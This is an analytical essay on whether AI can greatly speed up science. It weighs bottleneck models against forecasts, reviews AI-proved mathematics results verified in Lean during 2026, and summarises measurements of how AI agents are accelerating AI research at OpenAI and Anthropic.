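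Jones's favourite example is his own field, economics. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute. Data analysis is a large part of what economists do, yet their progress in understanding the economy hasn't sped up nearly as much. Jones takes this as a strong sign that θ is low, though he admitted in the San Francisco Fed talk that it is hard to say how to measure the rate of progress in economics.

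The example is persuasive only if computers took over a large share of the work. Suppose θ were 0, so that there was no ceiling, and calculation had a weight of 20% in economic research. A millionfold gain in calculation would then have made economics about 16 times as fast, and hardly anyone believes it did. With a weight of 3%, the same gain would have sped up economics by only about 50%, which nobody could rule out. Computing has not transformed economics by itself, but that could be because economists need many things besides computing or because each of those things is hard to replace, and only the second explanation concerns θ.

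### A formula without a ceiling

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse add physical inputs to their formula. They replace research effort S with a combination of cognitive labour C and physical inputs P, meaning physical labour, equipment and materials:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. The weight of 0.7 on thinking comes from the share of American research spending that goes to labour, which is practically the same statistic that Jones uses. MacAskill and Moorhouse then suppose that physical inputs do not grow. To make progress ten times as fast, cognitive labour has to rise about 80-fold at the start, which is only 3.7 times the 21.5-fold rise required in the version without physical inputs.

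The factor of 3.7 understates the full correction, because discoveries keep getting harder to make for the rest of the decade. To keep up the pace, cognitive labour also has to grow 57% a year instead of 40%. By the paper's rough method, it ends up about 7,400 times as large as at the start, rather than 620 times. The full correction is therefore a factor of about twelve, close to the paper's safety factor of ten. The paper's conservative forecast of a ten-million-fold rise is still far more than the required 7,400-fold rise. With the exact solution, the forecast rise gives about 170 years of progress in a decade, down from about 280.

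Two calculations that start from the same spending data disagree widely because they combine thinking and physical inputs differently. One uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which is Jones's formula with θ set to 0, and the other uses a harmonic average. Suppose that thinking has a weight of 0.7. Under Cobb-Douglas, each tenfold increase in thinking then multiplies research output fivefold, without limit, even if nobody builds another laboratory. If thinking becomes ten million times as abundant while physical inputs stay fixed, the combined input rises about 79,000-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 3.3-fold under the harmonic average. If research institutions could also move all the money they now spend on thinking into experiments, the harmonic average would allow about an 11-fold rise.

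Jones's cases can be recalculated for other values of θ. The table keeps his assumption that machines account for a third of spending.

| θ | Maximum speed-up from infinitely productive machines at today's machine tasks | Human tasks that AI must take over before a tenfold speed-up is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity (only the slowest task counts) | 1.5 | 85% |
| −1 (harmonic) | 2.25 | 53% |
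| −1/2 | 3.4 | 30% |
| −1/4 | 7.6 | 5% |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | No limit | None |

Someone who thinks θ is −1 will see automating laboratory work as the main obstacle to a compressed century, while someone who thinks it is −1/4 can almost ignore the problem. Both values imply bottlenecks, and they would be hard to tell apart without good data.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, reached a similar diagnosis for the economy as a whole. Their model is meant to turn disagreements about outcomes into disagreements about parameters. In it, the returns to intelligence level off if thinking and physical work are complements (θ < 0), and can keep growing if they are substitutes. They favor complements, but their baseline value for θ comes from studies of how easily factories replace workers with equipment. Some of their other evidence concerns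 individuals, such as a study of gifted children that rejected two future Nobel laureates because their IQs were too low. That is a good reason not to equate IQ with achievement, but it has little bearing on what a million tireless researchers could do.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how far computing and researchers can replace each other in AI research, where the experiments run on computers. They collected figures on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the companies responded by using a lot more computing per researcher, that suggests one can replace the other.

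The companies did use a lot more computing power, and the simplest version of the estimate gives a θ of about +0.6, which would mean that bottlenecks hardly matter. But AI models also became far larger, so a realistic experiment needed far more computing power than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-full-size experiments that a company could afford, rather than its raw computing power, the estimate changed to almost perfect complements (θ is minus infinity for perfect complements).

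The same 27 data points give values of θ at the top of the table or beyond the bottom of it, depending on how one counts experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they had no direct figures for research computing at most of the companies and assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. The spread in these estimates is a reason to doubt any forecast that gives a single value of θ with confidence.

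Even if θ is 0 today, it could change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point about AI research, where extra computing for AI workers could lose its value as human labour, experiments or data run short. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 0.7 would then shrink as thinking became more abundant. That figure describes a world in which thinking and laboratories have always grown roughly together.

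### Can researchers design their way around a bottleneck?

The bottleneck argument assumes that the list of tasks stays fixed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse reply mostly by questioning that assumption. If experiments are scarce, they argue, it is worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to choosing the best ones and analysing every result in great detail. AI researchers could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations in fields such as materials science and biochemistry. High returns would attract investment in laboratories, and people could move from desk work to running experiments, perhaps under the direction of AI, until robots took over.

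In terms of Jones's model, better experimental design would not only eliminate the work of design but also make running experiments more productive, because researchers would learn more from each one. This is a good reply, and Jones's worked cases leave it out, but the possible gain is limited. If one in ten of the candidates that people choose to test works, an AI that always picked a working candidate would produce ten times as many successes per test, and could do no better than that. If half the candidates already work, the AI could at most double the number of successes per test.

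AlphaFold turned finding a protein's shape, which used to require slow physical experiments, into a largely computational task. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed about 80 years to produce as many structures as AlphaFold predicted in one year. When an audience member asked Jones whether AI could overcome bottlenecks, he said that everything is a bottleneck until people get really good at it, "and then the other things become the bottleneck." He points out that drug design did not speed up nearly as much as finding protein shapes did, because a company that knows a protein's shape still has to find a compound that acts on it and test that compound in cells, animals and people.

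A series of AlphaFolds would raise the maximum speed-up a long way, because with θ at −1 it quadruples every time the share of research that AI hasn't touched halves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this repeated shrinking into a model of AI research. The tasks in it are complements, as in Jones's model, but each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share that only humans can do by a fixed percentage. The outcome then depends on how quickly that share shrinks. The model covers only the replacement of human thinking by machine thinking, and leaves out possible shortages of experiments.

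Kording and Marinescu likewise accept that technology may turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would make thinking a better substitute for physical work over time. But they expect the physical side to improve slowly. By their figures, the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, which works out to a halving around every 13 years, while the price of getting an AI model to do a given task halves about every six months.

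New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who examined particle physics, where people still did a large share of the important work after computers took over key tasks. Redesign is hardest where one experiment has to wait for the result of another, which is the situation the logarithmic formula represents.

This suggests that θ depends on how long researchers have to adapt. A laboratory with a fixed set of methods probably has a θ of about −1, so even with abundant AI reasoning, its instruments would soon limit its progress. Over ten years, the same laboratory could adopt different methods, buy different equipment and drop questions that need slow experiments. Jones's ceilings are therefore more convincing as forecasts for the first few years of powerful AI than for a decade. A ten-year forecast still needs some reason to expect laboratories to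 adapt quickly enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe plausible ways they could adapt, but do not measure how quickly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also count on fast fields to make up for slow ones. Jones doubts that fields average out this way, since slow sectors can hold back the economy just as slow tasks hold back a project. He thinks health is similar, because the body depends on many organs and the failure of one can be fatal. Somebody cured of cancer can still die of heart disease or develop dementia, so a breakthrough against one disease helps less than averaging progress across diseases would suggest. A large gain in lifespan requires progress against many diseases at once.

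### What becomes scarce when thinking is cheap?

Jones's formula needs a value for the share of research that AI leaves untouched, but doesn't identify the tasks in it. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), of the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory, tries to identify them. He imagines AI that outperforms people at almost all the computer-based work in science, at higher speed and lower cost, and asks what would then limit science. He lists four scarcities: selection, physical access, validation and institutional choice.

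He illustrates them with an imaginary search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut the list to 40. The programme can make six of them, and the measuring instrument has time for only two. If the first step were a thousand times as fast, the programme would have ten million compositions to choose from but could still measure only two.

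**Selection** means deciding which ideas deserve more computing and which few deserve an experiment. AI is not yet reliable at this. DeBardeleben cites a test of several ways to rank scientific hypotheses, in which even the best method fell far short of reliability. Producing more ideas does not always help. Pal and colleagues ran a hypothesis-generating system for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, its new concepts stopped taking it further from its starting point, although it kept finding new connections between them. The chosen projects may also look sensible one by one but all rest on the same mistaken assumption. DeBardeleben wants laboratories to reserve some capacity for experiments that could prove the whole programme wrong.

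**Physical access** is the shortage closest to Jones's argument. Accelerators have limited beam time, telescopes have full schedules, and someone may have to prepare a specimen or complete a safety review before a measurement can begin. Automated laboratories, in which an AI system proposes an experiment, runs it and chooses the next one, can relieve the shortage where samples and procedures are standard. They help much less with unique observations and large facilities. Simulations can rule out many candidates in advance, but researchers need real measurements to know when to trust a simulation, which limits how far the simulations that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for can replace experiments.

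**Validation** means establishing what the evidence supports. A model can write a detailed answer in seconds, but the measurements needed to check it may take weeks. In the search for a material, a promising reading is weak evidence until someone has checked the instrument's calibration and the sample's history. Asking several AI models is a weak substitute for these checks, because models trained on the same data can make the same error.

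**Institutional choice** is about who decides. A project leader may have two candidate materials but only one slot for testing, where one material would teach more and the other would meet an urgent need. More analysis can clarify the choice, but somebody still has to set the priority, accept the remaining risk and answer for the result. DeBardeleben argues that an institution can give an AI agent control of an experiment but not responsibility for it, because present agents do not face consequences as people do.

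DeBardeleben himself raises the objection that abundant reasoning should make selecting ideas and checking evidence easy too, since both are largely reasoning. He replies that some things lie outside computation. "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model," he writes, and authority has to come from an institution.

The reply works well for physical access. It works only partly for selection and validation, because AI could plausibly take over most of the ranking and checking, leaving only the parts that need new measurements and so depend on physical access. Institutional choice is a different kind of limit, since nothing physical prevents a laboratory or government from letting AI systems decide more, and a country in a hurry might do so. DeBardeleben also works for an institution whose main assets are unusual facilities, restricted data and public authority, all of which become more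 valuable if he is right.

If physical access is the main remaining constraint, the share of research that AI cannot do should differ greatly between fields. It would be close to zero for a theorem that a computer can check, and large for a drug that must be tested in patients over several years.

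## What has AI achieved in mathematics, where no experiment is needed?

In pure mathematics, and in the parts of computer science that consist of proofs, a researcher can propose, try out and check an idea entirely on a computer. These fields should therefore be among the first to speed up if thinking becomes abundant, and a lack of progress in them would have made the forecasts for medicine hard to take seriously. Between September and December 2026, AI settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, one of them 167 years old.

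### How a computer checks a proof

Most of these results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A Lean file keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. For example, *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) states that 2 = 2 and then proves it. Someone without a proof can write "sorry" in its place, but anyone who lists the theorem's assumptions will see the gap.

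A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the finished proof follows from the axioms, the rules of logic or earlier theorems. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how they found it. Authors can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem is the one its author had in mind. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone judging a Lean proof therefore has to check whether the formal statement matches the claim in English, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

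The Riemann hypothesis passed all four tests within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent checker checked all 17 million lines of code in the proof in under 28 minutes.

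The checkers themselves could have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spike in the bugs people found in them in 2026, once AI models had become good at looking for them. He responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, and this checker accepted the Riemann proof too.

### Why cheap checking makes extra thinking worth more

In February 2026, checking proofs was still slow. OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, but noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Suppose that one attempt in a hundred is right and an expert needs a week to judge each. Finding a correct proof then takes a hundred weeks of expert time, and a faster model only leaves more attempts waiting for review. If a program can check an attempt as long as the Riemann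 proof in 28 minutes, it can check a hundred of them in less than two days, so more work by the model produces more theorems.

A model can also use the checker while it works, so that it drops a wrong line of reasoning before building on it. DeBardeleben notes that OpenAI gave its agents Lean for this purpose.

Translating proofs into Lean or a similar language used to be the obstacle. Hales reports that people spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In September 2026 Anthropic's model translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that ordinary mathematicians can now translate the proofs in their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model.

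### The famous problems

**Navier–Stokes (September).** The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity in it becomes infinite in finite time. OpenAI's model showed that it can, at least when an outside force acts on the fluid. DeBardeleben reports that the work used up to 10,000 agents. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution in November.

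**Yang–Mills (October).** Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades, but nobody had proved that its equations define a consistent quantum theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). OpenAI's model proved that they do, which settles half of the problem. The proof leaves open the other half, which is whether the theory's lightest particle must have a mass above zero (the "mass gap").

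The same announcement included results in two other fields, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026). The model proved the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction, in all dimensions. It also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how long any algorithm must take to solve certain logic puzzles. Computer scientists had used that assumption to argue that many other problems have no fast solution, and those arguments no longer hold.

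**The Riemann hypothesis (20 November).** Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. This limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. For example, the estimate for primes below 10¹⁰⁰, roughly 4 × 10⁹⁷, is now certain to be right in about its first 46 digits. Many results that number theorists had proved by assuming the hypothesis are now established too. Alpöge's code also proves a generalisation to a family of related functions, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

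**Linear programming and the Hirsch conjecture (24 November).** Linear programming means finding the best plan under constraints that are simple sums, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Earlier algorithms that were guaranteed to be fast needed more steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. OpenAI's AI found a "strongly polynomial" algorithm, in which the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on the number of digits.

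In linear programming, the possible plans form a many-sided shape. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a reasonably short path along the edges joins any two corners of this shape, and OpenAI's AI disproved it. The disproof means that no version of the widely used simplex method, which moves along these edges, can be fast on every problem. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimization, calls this conjecture and the question of a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming the two big open problems of the field.

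**The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions (December).** Topologists count two shapes as the same if one can be stretched into the other without tearing. A stricter test also forbids creases. The conjecture was that any four-dimensional space that matches the sphere under the looser test also matches it under the stricter one. OpenAI's model constructed a space that matches the sphere only under the looser test. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean checked the existence of one such space, and that the accompanying papers argue there are infinitely many.

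In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Six were still open when 2026 began. AI settled two of them and half of a third in under eleven weeks.

People still contributed a good deal. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. One of OpenAI's two routes to the Poincaré result follows a programme that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop, as Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* Lean has so far checked only the other route, and Morrison writes that the one based on the programme may be "nonsense".

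Famous problems are also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up mathematics. On the day of the Riemann announcement, a mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed to a "very serious" human attempt at a proof, about a thousand pages long, that had so far held up under months of review. If that attempt is sound, Claude brought the answer forward by months rather than decades.

### Hundreds of smaller results

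Success on many problems is better evidence than a few spectacular results, which could come from luck or unusual effort. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 open problems. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

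The number of problems posed matters as much as the number of results. In the summer, OpenAI published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) read that as the cost of each result and pointed out that OpenAI had not reported how many other problems it had tried without success. For October, we estimate that the model succeeded on about 9% of the posed problems, assuming each family answers one of them.

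The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. That figure covers only the successes, but if the failed attempts took as long, all 4,000 attempts would have used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. Even several times that would be very little time for an open research problem.

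Not all of the results are certain. By 12 November, OpenAI had retracted three papers that had no Lean code, because of a sign error. Lean code came with 290 of the results, but in about 38 cases it didn't state the main theorem. For instance, one paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. According to Xena, nobody had yet run the four tests systematically on the rest, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

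Mathematicians outside the AI companies keep a much older list, a table of records for the degree-diameter problem. The problem is to find how large a network can be when there are limits on the number of links at each point and the number of steps between any two points. The table gives the largest known network for 126 combinations of these limits. Its log for 2026 lists 192 new records by 7 October, which changed 80 of the 126 entries. A computer can check a new record exactly by measuring the distances in the network.

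DeBardeleben, who compiled these figures, warns that earlier record-keeping was incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI was responsible. The 192 records also include repeated improvements to the same entry, so the count overstates the overall progress. But progress on nearly two thirds of the entries in about nine months is hard to explain by a single new trick for a special case.

We can't calculate a speed-up in Amodei's sense from these results without knowing how many of the 4,000 problems people would have solved in the same period, and how much the answers matter. I could be reading too much or too little into the numbers, but a tenfold increase in the rate at which researchers settle well-defined problems no longer looks far-fetched.

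### What mathematicians run short of now

Alpöge tried to turn the Riemann proof into something people could read, but the attempt passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet understand why in a way they could use elsewhere.

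Mathematicians mostly value proofs for the ideas in them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. In their example, the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a formal proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions before the human team working on it had finished. The team found the code so hard to clean up that it was better to throw it away and write its own, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues also call most of the write-ups in OpenAI's October collection impenetrable, but they praise two other AI results, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, because mathematicians understood them and built on them.

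If mathematicians spend a quarter of their effort absorbing other people's work and AI does nothing to help with it, Jones's rule with θ at −1 gives a maximum speed-up of 16, however many theorems the models prove. That limit disappears if the goal is only to know which statements are true. It would be higher if AI learned to explain its proofs well, which seems likely, since explaining is cognitive labour too. But it is harder to train AI to write readable proofs than correct ones, because no kernel can check whether a reader has understood a proof.

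Review takes time even when a computer has checked every step. Five experts, led by the physicist David Gross, examined the Yang–Mills proof. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they expected to finish checking the Lean proof very soon. In a statement on 25 November, they reported that OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. For a problem like this, the hard part is establishing that "the theorem proved is the one announced".

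They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof depends on. Mathematicians had made similar complaints about the Navier–Stokes result. Credit matters for fairness and also for future progress, since people may stop sharing half-finished ideas if a company with thousands of agents can complete them first.

Someone also has to choose the problems. Mathematicians had already spent years finding the 4,000 open questions that OpenAI posed and stating them clearly. The October figures measure only AI's success at answering such questions. The pace could fall once the easier ones are gone, unless AI also becomes good at asking new questions worth answering.

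Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard that month to discuss how the profession should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends new incentives for different kinds of scholarly work, curated libraries of results, and formal libraries that subject experts guide and maintain. It acknowledges that many of these changes may temporarily add to the burden on faculty, who are already in short supply.

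### Does this carry over to fields that need measurements?

A model that settles hundreds of open questions is doing original research, at least where the question is clear. The results therefore remove the objection to the forecasts that AI can only rearrange what people already know. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast depends on models eventually being able to do almost all the thinking in research, and mathematics was one of the harder tests of that ability.

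But mathematics is also where AI should do best. A model can make thousands of wrong guesses using only computing time, and a checker can identify the correct one. In biology, the speed-up also depends on how many physical tests AI can avoid or run faster, and the record in mathematics doesn't show that.

Antipov (2026) points out in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* that experiments at large accelerators had confirmed the predictions of Yang–Mills theory long before OpenAI's model proved that the theory exists mathematically. The proof gives the theory's calculations a firmer basis, but engineers and experimental physicists don't need to change how they work.

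Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's mathematical ability could accelerate discoveries in medicine, engineering and other fields that depend on mathematics. That is plausible where the obstacle is a calculation or an algorithm. Existing software already solves very large linear programming problems quickly, however, and the new algorithm's better worst-case guarantee may not make a typical delivery schedule any faster to compute. The networks in the degree-diameter table could help with the design of computer systems, though a record-setting network would still have to work with real cables and switches.

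The effects may reach cryptography sooner, because a mathematical weakness in a code can be used as soon as someone finds it, without a factory or clinical trial. Willison notes that Anthropic had used Claude to discover cryptographic weaknesses, at a cost of $100,000 in tokens, shortly before OpenAI's ten results came out. The immediate practical result of such a discovery, however, is that everyone who relies on the code has repairs to make.

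## Does automating AI research speed it up?

AI research falls between mathematics and biology in how much experiments slow it down. Its experiments run on computers, so nobody has to wait for cells to grow, but they use scarce chips, and the biggest experiments take months. AI agents now do a great deal of the work. Automation has gone further here than in any other science, and AI companies have measured it in some detail. The best outside estimate, which covers only one company, is that progress there has become about twice as fast.

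### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. By September, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025.

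Workdays are a crude measure, because eight hours an agent spends watching a training run count the same as eight hours a scientist spends thinking of a better one. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

In a second *Research acceleration* report, from November, OpenAI estimated how often agents finish a task without help. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

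An agent with a 46% success rate can save much less than 46% of a researcher's time, because describing tasks and checking results also takes time. Suppose a researcher spends 15 minutes describing a three-hour task to an agent and 30 minutes checking the result, then does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, delegating takes slightly longer on average than doing the task by hand. At 46%, it saves an average of about 38 minutes per task, or a fifth of the three hours. In practice, people rescue some of the failures by stepping in. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data involved at least one human intervention.

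Long projects are harder still. If a project has five tasks and an agent has an independent 46% chance of completing each, it will finish the project unaided about 2% of the time.

These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and a completed task may not lead to a better model, so they don't measure progress in AI. OpenAI also had more chips than before, so the agents were not the only cause of the extra experiments. The company expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because of bottlenecks. Similarly, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

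### Ten times the labour, twice the progress

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

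The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Other analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

Factors other than AI labour could also have caused part of the acceleration, and METR accepts that they probably did in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't one of them. New training methods are a more likely cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by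 step before they answer.

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. If each normally supplies half of the progress and only the software part speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
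2. Better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra combines them in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, so labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of that, the necessary increase in labour is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weak evidence, though. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

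The second step matters most because it sets Jones's θ to 0, which rules out any ceiling. With θ at −1 and the same equal weights, the pace of software progress could at most double, so a threefold gain would be impossible. If the company also moved its salary budget into chips, the pace could at most quadruple, and a threefold gain would take about 40 times the labour. So if METR's estimate is right, either the bottlenecks in AI research are weaker than θ = −1 implies, or Anthropic's researchers have become faster than even they believe.

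### Do models choose good experiments?

Agents that run more experiments are useful only if the experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments, using eight open-ended research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning language models. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI coder runs it and reports the result. The model then interprets the result and proposes the next experiment. Every model is paired with the same coder, so differences in the models' own coding skill don't affect the comparison.

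Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, without AI advice. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

A model's score measures how efficiently it uses chips. If the best expert attempt took 40 hours to reach a result and the model reaches it in 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, equivalent to taking about 17 hours instead of 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and results differ greatly between them. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

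The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, measured against the experts, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

These trends conflict less than they seem to, because improvements tend to be small late in an attempt. If an expert's last 20 hours add very little to the score, a model that is only slightly better can match the final score in half the time, which counts as a 2. A forecaster estimating how much better the resulting AI will be should therefore put more weight on the slower trend.

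Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model compare 540 of the AI submissions with the existing literature. None contained a new component, and most of the stronger ones combined known techniques. None of the human experts' submissions contained an invention either, so this may reflect what anyone can do with 40 hours on one chip.

The experts were better than Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 at recognising when a higher score was due to luck. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

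The tasks come with a clear score, which makes them easier than real research in one important way. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of them, so models had to invent their own measure of progress. The efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the score.

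TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something close to this by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the verdict of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher.

### When progress feeds on itself

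Unlike other fields, AI research makes a product that can do the research. If better software halves the computing power needed to run a model, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which then improve the software further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this loop would speed up or die away once AI does all the work.

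The answer depends on the returns to research effort, r, the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. In the idea production function, r equals λ/β, where λ is the benefit of extra researchers and β is how strongly past discoveries make new ideas harder to find.

If λ = 1.4 and β = 1, then r = 1.4. When software quality doubles, so does the number of AI researchers, which alone would make progress 2.6 times as fast. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which halves the pace. Progress is therefore 1.3 times as fast as before, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If λ = 0.6 instead, the extra researchers alone would make progress only 1.5 times as fast, which is too little to offset the halving, so the next doubling takes 32% longer. The table continues both series, starting from the 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues use as the current doubling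 time.

| r | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.5, 5.9, 7.8, 10.3, 13.6 | 42 |
| 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 1.4 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 | 14 |

Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI research to estimate r, and their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r is the average of these values and there are no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation.

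The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes the case in which progress fades. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field. Because the number of researchers and the supply of chips were both growing quickly at the time, this kind of estimate can easily attribute to researchers the progress that chips made possible.

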